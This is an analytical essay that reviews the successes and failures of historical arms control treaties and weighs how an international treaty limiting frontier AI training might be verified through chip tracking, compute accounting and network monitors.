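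Armies show the same pattern. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many of them had thicker armour and heavier guns. But Germany grouped its tanks together, gave them radios and trained their crews to work with aircraft, and France fell in six weeks.

Ukraine's experience shows how much work it takes to use AI well in war, even when the technology is cheap. By Bondar's count, Ukraine's forces bought nearly two million drones in 2024, but only about 10,000 were AI-enhanced, although the software already existed and the need was desperate. Useful drones also require pilots, repair shops, explosives and programmers who change the code when the enemy changes its jamming. A militant group can download a model in an afternoon, but would need years and a safe territory to build the rest. It can still kill people with a handful of drones, so the difficulty of using AI well limits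 its ability to take territory more than its ability to kill.

Washington aimed the chip controls mainly at China's ability to build leading models. But running a model for millions of users also takes many chips, and AI Frontiers suggests that the shortage may make it harder for China to deploy its models at scale. If Ding is right that use matters more than invention, the controls may be doing the most damage to China's economy. The shortage would affect its armed forces last, because the government can supply them before other users.

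## What did past arms control treaties achieve, and why did some fail?

A government can restrict its own exports alone, but agreed limits need the consent of the rival they restrain. Governments have negotiated such limits for more than a century. Supporters of an AI treaty tend to cite the ones that held and sceptics the ones that collapsed, but they often mean different things by success. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count an agreement as successful if it restrains states in developing, producing, deploying or using a weapon, so a treaty can meet their standard without preventing any wars.

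An arms control treaty can reduce the number of weapons, make war less horrible, or make wars rarer, and it may do any one of these without the others. Two navies that scrap half their battleships can still fight each other with the rest, and an army that gives up poison gas can kill just as many people with shells.

### The Hague, 1899

In 1899 delegates from 26 states met at The Hague at the Russian tsar's invitation. The conference adopted declarations against three new weapons: bullets that expand in the body, projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas and, for five years, explosives dropped from balloons. The delegates provided for no inspectors, so each side would find out during war whether the other had complied.

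French and German troops tried irritant gas in the first months of the First World War, with little effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. When the Allies protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only gas from projectiles. That was correct, but the German army had already fired gas shells twice, and they had failed to work. The British retaliated with chlorine a few months later, and by the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead.

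The rule on bombing from the air also failed. A second conference renewed it in 1907, but Germany and France did not sign the renewal, and a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège within weeks of the outbreak of war. The delegates had also forbidden the bombardment of "undefended" towns, but they did not foresee that hardly any town could defend itself against aircraft. Only the ban on expanding bullets has mostly held among armies, although police forces and hunters use such bullets because they stop a target more reliably.

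Lamberth and Scharre conclude in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that European leaders foresaw which weapons would cause great suffering but not how the technology would develop. For example, the gas declaration banned one method of delivery, and German chemists found another.

### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets of enormous new battleships that they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building for ten years and scrap many of the ships they had. The United States gave up 30 existing or planned battleships and battlecruisers, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

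Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new ship of these types could exceed 35,000 tons, so Britain and the United States could each have 15 ships of the maximum size, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each.

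The treaty had no provision for inspection. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the powers expected to see any cheating for themselves, because battleships take years to build and shipyards are hard to hide. That was reasonable for the number of ships, but observers could not measure a ship's weight by looking at it. Italy built cruisers and later battleships well over the weight limits and reported false weights for them.

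Governments also moved their money into ships that the Washington treaty left unrestricted. The treaty limited the size of cruisers (10,000 tons) and their guns (eight inches), but not their number, and navies soon competed in building cruisers of exactly that size. Its limits on aircraft carriers covered only those above 10,000 tons, so Japan designed one below that weight. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits for smaller warships, and the powers agreed on them only in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The Washington treaty also let each navy convert some of the hulls it was due to scrap into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

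Japanese naval planners believed they needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the Pacific, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave them 60%. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for the lower figure. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted it because Japan had less than a fifth of America's economic output and would lose an arms race. He reasoned that the treaty held back the Americans more than the Japanese. Many of his officers saw the ratio only as an insult, and their view prevailed in the 1930s. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. In 1937 it laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 65,000 tons, in such secrecy that American intelligence underestimated the size of its guns until after the war.

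The Washington Naval Treaty reduced the number of battleships for about 14 years and saved its members a great deal of money. It did not prevent the Pacific war, and it could not have stopped the Japanese army from invading Manchuria in 1931. It may have helped to keep the peace in the 1920s, but the powers signed agreements on China and the Pacific islands at the same conference, and historians cannot separate the treaty's effects from those of the other agreements.

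Events after the treaty lapsed fit Fearon's account of preventive war. In July 1940 the American Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70%. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet would be about 70% the size of the American fleet in late 1941 but only 30% by 1944. An American oil embargo made waiting even more damaging for Japan. The treaty had prevented such a large and rapid shift in power while it was in force.

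### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The Washington treaty limited ships that all its members already had. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. That March, a committee under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the former head of a public power authority, worked out a plan for international ownership. The financier Bernard Baruch altered the plan and presented it to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

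Baruch's speech, which appears as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, from uranium mines onwards. Nations could run harmless research reactors under licence. Inspection would be much easier because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so an inspector who found anyone else running one would not have to establish its purpose. The Authority would also do its own research on explosives so that it always knew enough to recognise cheating. Its plants would be spread across many countries. Baruch estimated that a government that seized one might need 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. Negotiators now call this interval breakout time.

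Baruch added "condign punishments" for violators and said no great power could use its UN Security Council veto to escape them. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original Acheson–Lilienthal report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that month that delegates received the speech warmly but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

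The harder problem was who would go first. Under the American plan, other countries would accept inspection and international ownership in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners while its rival kept the bomb. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, records that Gromyko's draft would "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks. The Americans would then have disarmed without knowing whether Soviet scientists were building a bomb, as they in fact were. Each government wanted the other to take the risk of going first, but could not make its own promise to follow credible.

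The commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, and the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. Talks dragged on until the Soviet atomic test of 1949. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957.

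Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. The American and Soviet governments mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* support this view, indicating that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or desirable. If so, a softer veto clause would not have saved the plan.

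People who write about AI draw different lessons from this failure. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *Cold War to Code War* that it shows states resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would gain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that most researchers also treat it as a warning, though some have revived the idea of international ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in it, because a government seriously considered giving up its monopoly, and a proposal that would normally have seemed naive became official policy. But they warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single case, since one large shock could have changed the outcome.

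### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the selection problem

Governments then agreed to a more modest treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian plants to bombs.

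In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003. Inspectors had found in 1992 that North Korea had given a false account of its plutonium, but it still tested a bomb in 2006. In Iraq, inspectors missed a large secret programme until the 1991 Gulf War because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. Governments later agreed on stronger inspections, which each member can choose whether to accept.

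The treaty may not explain the difference between the number Kennedy feared and the actual number, because of a selection problem: states tend to sign treaties that require what they already mean to do. Suppose that 90 governments out of 100 have no wish for a bomb and ten want one. The 90 sign, the ten refuse, and eight of the ten go on to build bombs. None of the members and 80% of the non-members would then have bombs, although the treaty had not changed anyone's behaviour. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a general form of this argument in 1996, warning that high compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little.

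Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining or refusing other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments, and so how likely it was to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had helped to limit their spread.

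That is better evidence than a simple count, but it is not conclusive. A government that likes treaties in general may refuse this one because it wants a bomb, as India did. Other pressures worked alongside the treaty. In the 1970s the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection, to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes.

Having fewer nuclear states does not necessarily mean fewer wars, either. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Israel had prepared the attack long before the vote, but a rule against acquiring a weapon still gives other states a reason, or a pretext, to attack a country they suspect of breaking it.

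### Germs and chemicals

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapons, whereas the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only using such weapons in war. The two conventions differ most in how members check on each other.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers doubted that germs were of much use to a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that poorer states might find them a cheap substitute. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbade members to develop, make or store germs and toxins in types or quantities that had no peaceful justification. It did not provide for inspectors or a permanent organisation. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

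The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that pretended to do civilian research and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. He later led a team that visited the city, mapped where the victims had been, and showed in 1994 that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. President Yeltsin had by then admitted the cause, but other governments had been uncertain about it for more than a decade.

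Ken Alibek, deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had long believed the Americans were running a secret biological weapons programme too. He toured American sites in December 1991, found that they were not, and defected the following year. The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, so a country that complied with it could not prove that it was doing so.

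The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Each member must declare its stocks and factories and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses, so the convention sorts chemicals into three groups according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Companies that handle more than set amounts must report them and accept routine inspections. A member can also demand a sudden inspection of any site in another member state, though none has ever done so. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared.

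The Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated a larger arsenal under inspection than any other treaty, but members have still cheated. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW, which oversees the treaty, later found that Syrian forces had kept using chlorine and sarin. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its entire stock. According to the British government, Russian operatives tried to kill a former spy in Salisbury the following year with a Russian nerve agent. Inspection made large stockpiles hard to keep, but a few grams are easy to hide, and nobody could force a government to stop after investigators had found it responsible.

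Inspection may not fully explain why the chemical and biological weapons conventions had different results, although people who cite them usually conclude that it does. Governments agreed on the biological convention in the middle of the Cold War and the chemical one just after it, when Russia wanted Western help and could not afford its old arsenal. The weapons also differ physically. A militarily useful chemical stockpile weighs thousands of tonnes and fills guarded depots, whereas a laboratory can grow a biological weapon from a small vial in the same equipment that makes vaccines. Negotiators spent years on an inspection scheme for the biological convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing company secrets and research on defences.

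But the American argument may have been too pessimistic. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, under a private arrangement between their governments and the Soviet Union, and found strong evidence of an offensive programme, including chambers for testing explosive devices. The programme was so big that even a short visit turned up evidence, but the experts might have missed a small one.

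### Missiles and warheads

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had only two parties, and they gave each other's inspectors far more access. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some of these could reach their targets in about ten minutes. A government that has only minutes to judge a warning may launch its own missiles by mistake, so eliminating these missiles made both sides safer. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each country kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

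The treaty lasted until 2019. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile, Russia denied breaking the treaty, and both suspended it before the Americans withdrew. Scharre and Lamberth also point to strain from China, which had not signed and was free to build the missiles the other two had given up. This worried Russian officials as early as 2007 and later American strategists.

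New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. They exchanged data on their forces and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time in decades. China had at least 600 warheads by 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. That is far fewer than the United States or Russia has, but enough to make a two-country agreement less attractive to Washington.

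The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. Both the treaties and the end of the Cold War, which removed much of the reason for having so many, contributed to this decline. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty or inspectors. The formal treaties provided for inspections and data exchanges, which gave each side a reliable picture of the other's long-range forces that announcements alone would not have given.

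### Lasers and landmines

In 1995, governments banned laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Such weapons were close to practical use, and a Chinese manufacturer had shown one at arms fairs that year. The ban does not provide for inspections, yet no army is known to have issued blinding lasers to its troops. Lamberth and Scharre think it worked partly because the negotiators had learned from cases like the 1899 gas declaration and banned a purpose instead of a technical feature such as beam power. Engineers therefore could not escape the rule by changing the design.

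States are more likely to ban weapons they don't badly want, and this selection problem is severe for the ban on blinding lasers. Armies gave up little, because soldiers can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle an enemy temporarily. If armies would otherwise have used them to blind people, the ban spared some soldiers a dreadful injury. But it is weak evidence that states will give up something they badly want.

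Landmines were different because armies had already used them widely. A 1980 agreement tried to protect civilians from them by requiring fences, signs and records, but many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. A group of charities campaigned for a complete ban. When the existing forum, which required consensus, could not agree on one, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate outside it. In 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning mines designed to explode when a person touches or comes near them. Members report on their stocks every year but face no routine inspections. They have destroyed more than 53 million mines. Landmine Monitor, which the campaigners publish, recorded about 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, though part of the fall came from mine clearance and wars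 ending.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia, and all five were out by the end of February 2026. The treaty does not allow a member to leave while it is at war, so Ukraine, which was already at war, declared its obligations suspended, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

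These departures are bad news for the treaty, but they also help with the selection problem, because they suggest that the treaty did more than record what its members already meant to do. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines that its army had counted on to defend a very long border. It now wants such mines back, and the treaty's ban on them gave it a reason to leave.

### Outlawing war itself

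All these agreements left governments free to go to war with whatever weapons remained. The Kellogg–Briand Pact, named after the American and French foreign ministers who promoted it, renounced war itself "as an instrument of national policy". Fifteen governments, including those of Germany, Italy and Japan, signed it in Paris in August 1928, and most other states soon joined. The pact had no inspectors, court or penalties. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. Baruch probably had the pact in mind when he told the UN commission in 1946 that earlier attempts at "simple renunciation" had failed.

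The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the pact should be judged by what happened to conquest rather than by whether war stopped. Before 1928, international law allowed a state to go to war over an unpaid debt or a broken promise and to keep the land it won. Once war was illegal, conquest no longer gave a state legal ownership of land. The United States refused to recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria, and after 1945 the victors reversed most of the conquests made since 1928. By their count, before the pact an average state could expect to lose territory to a conqueror about once in a human lifetime, but after 1948 only once or twice in a thousand years. They say states now enforce the rule mainly by shutting offenders out of trade and other benefits.

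Critics accept that large conquests became rare but doubt that the pact was responsible. The political scientist Stephen Walt answered in *Foreign Policy* that there was still no reason to think it had accomplished anything. The decline came 20 years after the pact, following a world war it had failed to prevent. By then nuclear weapons, American alliances and the UN Charter had appeared, and modern economies had made land less valuable to a conqueror. In 2020 Dan Altman found that states had kept seizing territory by force since 1945, but had turned to small pieces that they could take quickly and hope to keep without a war.

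Hathaway and Shapiro can reply that someone had to make conquest illegal before the UN Charter could confirm the rule, and that the Nuremberg prosecutors relied on the pact when they charged German leaders with waging aggressive war. The pact is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, though no one can measure how large. Russia's annexations of Crimea in 2014 and four more Ukrainian regions in 2022 show how much the rule depends on enforcement. Most governments have refused to recognise the annexations, but their refusal has not returned the land to Ukraine.

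### Which treaties did which?

| Agreement | Fewer weapons | Less horrible war | Fewer wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declarations, 1899 | No | Expanding bullets only | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Yes, until 1936 | Not its aim | Perhaps, while it lasted |
| Kellogg–Briand Pact, 1928 | Not its aim | Not its aim | Perhaps fewer conquests, much later |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Never took effect | Never took effect | Never took effect |
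| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Probably fewer nuclear states | Not its main aim | Unclear |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes in the West, no in the Soviet Union | Unclear | No sign |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, until 2019 | Not its aim | Perhaps less risk of war by mistake |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Mostly | No sign |
| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | Perhaps | Probably | No |
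| Landmine ban, 1997 | Yes | Yes, especially for civilians | No |
| New START, 2010 | Yes, until 2026 | Not its aim | Perhaps less risk of war by mistake |

Arms control treaties have their weakest record on reducing the number of wars, the result that matters most to anyone looking for defences of peace. This is partly because we can't observe the wars that a treaty prevented, but also because the bans on horrible weapons were not meant to prevent war. The treaties that most plausibly did so limited forces that could change the balance of power quickly or strike without warning.

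### Why some limits hold

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against the cruel injuries it causes, the harm to civilians and the danger to political stability. Military value counts for most, which is why chemical disarmament has gone much further than nuclear disarmament, although nuclear weapons are far more harmful. A limit works best when it is clear, armies can obey it in practice, each side can see whether the other is obeying, and only a few states need to agree. Its legal form hardly matters. In war, states hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind.

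Poison gas and the bombing of cities are a good test of these factors, because the Hague conferences had tried to restrain both and the same governments had to decide about them again in the Second World War. In 1939 the major powers had thousands of tons of gas, and Britain and Germany had bombers that could reach each other's cities. Both countries at first avoided attacking each other's civilians. They barely used gas on the battlefield during the war, but by its end they had bombed dozens of cities.

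People dreaded both gas and bombing, so horror does not explain the difference. Military value explains part of it. Generals knew from the previous war that gas achieved little against troops with masks, while many air commanders had great faith in bombing. Scharre and Lamberth think the clarity of the limit mattered more. They borrow the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a limit so simple that enemies can settle on it without talking. "No gas" was such a limit, but there was no equivalent for bombing because both sides accepted that pilots could attack ships, factories and railways, and most factories and railways were in towns.

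An army could also obey the rule on gas more easily than the rule on bombing. A government could keep its gas locked in depots, but its bombers had to fly at night with poor navigation. On 24 August 1940 several German crews lost their way and bombed central London, which Hitler had forbidden. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered mass attacks on London. Each government thought it was retaliating. With gas, fear of retaliation kept both sides from starting. That fear restrained only countries whose enemies could retaliate. Japan used gas against China, which had no gas of its own.

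James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which Scharre and Lamberth cite, supports their emphasis on retaliation. It found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did too. The rest of their explanation is harder to test. They chose the factors after looking at the outcomes and didn't weight them, so it is difficult to predict the result when two factors conflict. The ban on expanding bullets fits their explanation poorly. It has lasted since 1899, even though the bullets are useful and cause injuries no worse than those from many lawful weapons. Scharre and Lamberth call the ban strange, and suggest that it survived partly because it built on an earlier ban on exploding bullets.

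## Could a treaty limiting advanced AI work?

Only a few states would need to agree to an AI treaty at first, which is one of the advantages Scharre and Lamberth look for. The United States and China build most of the leading models, and together they could put heavy pressure on other states. But each would have to check whether the other was complying, and governments have usually refused to let rivals inspect them closely enough to do that.

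### Why rivals refuse inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016. They ask why rivals do not agree to keep the same balance of power while spending less. Fearon asked the same question about war, but wars are rare, whereas nearly every state arms itself.

Arms control agreements are rare, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its radars and fuel tanks are. A deal therefore has to let inspectors see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack.

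A simplified version of their model shows how these two requirements can conflict. Suppose state B could try to build a banned weapon in secret. The attempt would lower B's payoff by 2 and have a 10% chance of success this year. Success would raise B's payoff by 60 compared with having no deal, so its temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 60 − 2 = 4. State A can reward B for complying, and stop the rewards if the weapon appears or if A catches B working on it.

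If A relies on spies who catch 5% of unfinished attempts and B cheats, B's probability of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. To outweigh the temptation, the reward must be at least 4 ÷ 0.145, or about 28. If avoiding an arms race saves the two sides only 20 between them, A cannot offer that much. Inspectors who catch 30% of attempts raise the probability to 0.37, so a reward of about 11 is enough and A keeps 9. But if the inspectors' findings would also raise A's gain from attacking B by more than 9, A does better to break the deal. B can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out.

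Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it thought the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to keep Germany weak, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could count from outside.

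Agreement in these cases also faced other obstacles, including domestic politics, which Vaynman has since written about in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to New Books Network's summary of the book, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

### Two tests for a dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. They asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also asked how widely armies and businesses use each technology, which determines how much inspectors would see beyond what they came to check.

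| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s | Warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since the 1970s |

Long-range rockets show how much the first test matters. When the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still used open launch pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

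Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand box a "dead zone". They place five technologies there, and states have agreed an arms control treaty on only one, biotechnology. That treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few uses, so inspectors at the plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about reactors. They mentioned no danger to their conventional forces, and thought inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

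The software in AI weapons fails both tests. A program that recognises lorries can help a farmer or a drone pilot, and armies use similar programs in many systems. Vaynman and Volpe therefore predict that arms control for AI in general will face insurmountable obstacles. This prediction extends their theory to AI without testing it, because their 24 cases exclude technologies that only enable other weapons.

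Training frontier models is a less clear case. War on the Rocks points out that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation that needs power and cooling and depends on a narrow supply chain, all of which make it easier to monitor. But the same cluster may serve researchers, businesses, spies and soldiers.

A cap on training can forbid every run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, so it does not have to separate these users. Inspectors still have the difficult job of telling training from the ordinary use of finished models, and large runs from small ones, but they can do it without judging anyone's intentions. The second test remains a problem, because the inspected building may contain commercial secrets and military intelligence.

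### Are chips like uranium?

Many plans for an AI treaty borrow from nuclear arms control and treat chips like uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works by Sophia Hatz, collects the main criticisms of this comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies play a much larger part in developing AI, and digital systems are harder to detect. AI also changes quickly and unpredictably, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

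Another difference is that a treaty that counts chips could leave trained models in place. An owner could surrender every chip used to train a model and keep a copy of it, whereas a state that hands over the uranium in a bomb gives up the bomb. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* adds that arms control has historically relied on things outsiders could observe, such as weapons tests and quantities, but a bystander cannot see AI in use.

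Hatz replies that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where they differ, because knowing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is instructive. In a study she reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Leaders who think they can win the AI race safely have no such motive. This is a more serious obstacle than the physical differences, because better inspection technology would not remove it.

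### How to check a limit on training

Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres were doing only what their owners declared, and that there were no secret ones.

Governments could start with a register in which each country declares its chips. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could do this immediately if they gave inspectors access. Inspectors would notice a missing rack of chips, but not chips the owner had never declared. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factories onwards instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run across several sites. Future chips might report their own location, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret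 key could fake the report.

Counting chips doesn't show how they are used, so a data centre could also keep accounts of its computing time. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a number that 1,600 H100s could complete in about a week. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has about 43,000 chip-weeks of computing time each month. Its owner would have to account for more than 96% of that time to show that no run had broken the limit.

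Inspectors could check the accounts by repeating samples of the work. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and the inspectors would pick some intervals at random, run them again and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, repeating 50 randomly chosen intervals would have a 92% chance of exposing at least one false one. This catches false accounts of declared work but cannot detect undeclared chips. A clever developer might also design code and data to fool the test. The repeat runs need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the model, and building one is difficult.

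Sealed monitors on the cables between chips could compare the traffic, as it happens, with the work the owner has declared. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections is about 200 gigabytes, while a written answer to a user takes a few kilobytes. Alternatively, inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips to a speed that is fast enough for answers but too slow for training. At one gigabit per second, sending 200 gigabytes would take 27 minutes, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

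Scher and Thiergart think such speed limits would need only minor changes to existing technology, but the limits might miss training methods that exchange much less data. Power meters could provide another check by showing whether a data centre was using more electricity than its declared work required.

People can reveal what these devices miss. An engineer who knows about a secret data centre may report it, and interviews may expose contradictions between colleagues. Both methods are available now, but they depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal or frightened they are. Spies and satellites do not need the other side's permission, but a government may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing how it got it.

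In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine these methods into six layers: security features inside chips, network monitors, power and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They interviewed 18 experts and found plausible workarounds for every technical problem they identified. But they expect that cheats could get past the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise say most of the methods they studied need years of development, though they think one kind of sealed monitor could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years.

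Baker and colleagues designed their layers to oversee thousands of advanced chips running for several months. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is much harder to check, because 1,600 chips could exceed it in a week. Baker and colleagues' optimism therefore applies to a looser treaty than campaigners for the strictest limits want.

These devices could also ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. A sealed monitor might report only whether a data centre's activity matched its declaration, without revealing anything about the models inside. But both sides would have to examine the monitor first, since it could also be used to spy.

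### Software inside weapons

Inspectors would have far less evidence to check if a treaty limited the AI inside weapons. The guidance computers in drones look like the ones in factory robots. An inspector might confirm that a drone attacks only when a person approves the target, but its owner could install different software a day later and delete it before the next visit.

Closer inspection would also endanger the inspected army. An enemy who could read the army's targeting code would learn how to disguise a tank or jam a drone's camera. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors would need to see a lot to detect cheating, and what they saw would be directly useful in battle.

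Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like military AI, states should agree on rules of behaviour, such as which targets their weapons may attack. Other countries can observe an attack without inspecting any code, but by then the damage has been done, and they may not know whether a person or a program chose the target. A treaty might also limit visible hardware, such as the number or range of drones. That could restrain an army without deciding what its software may do.

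### The 2025 draft agreement

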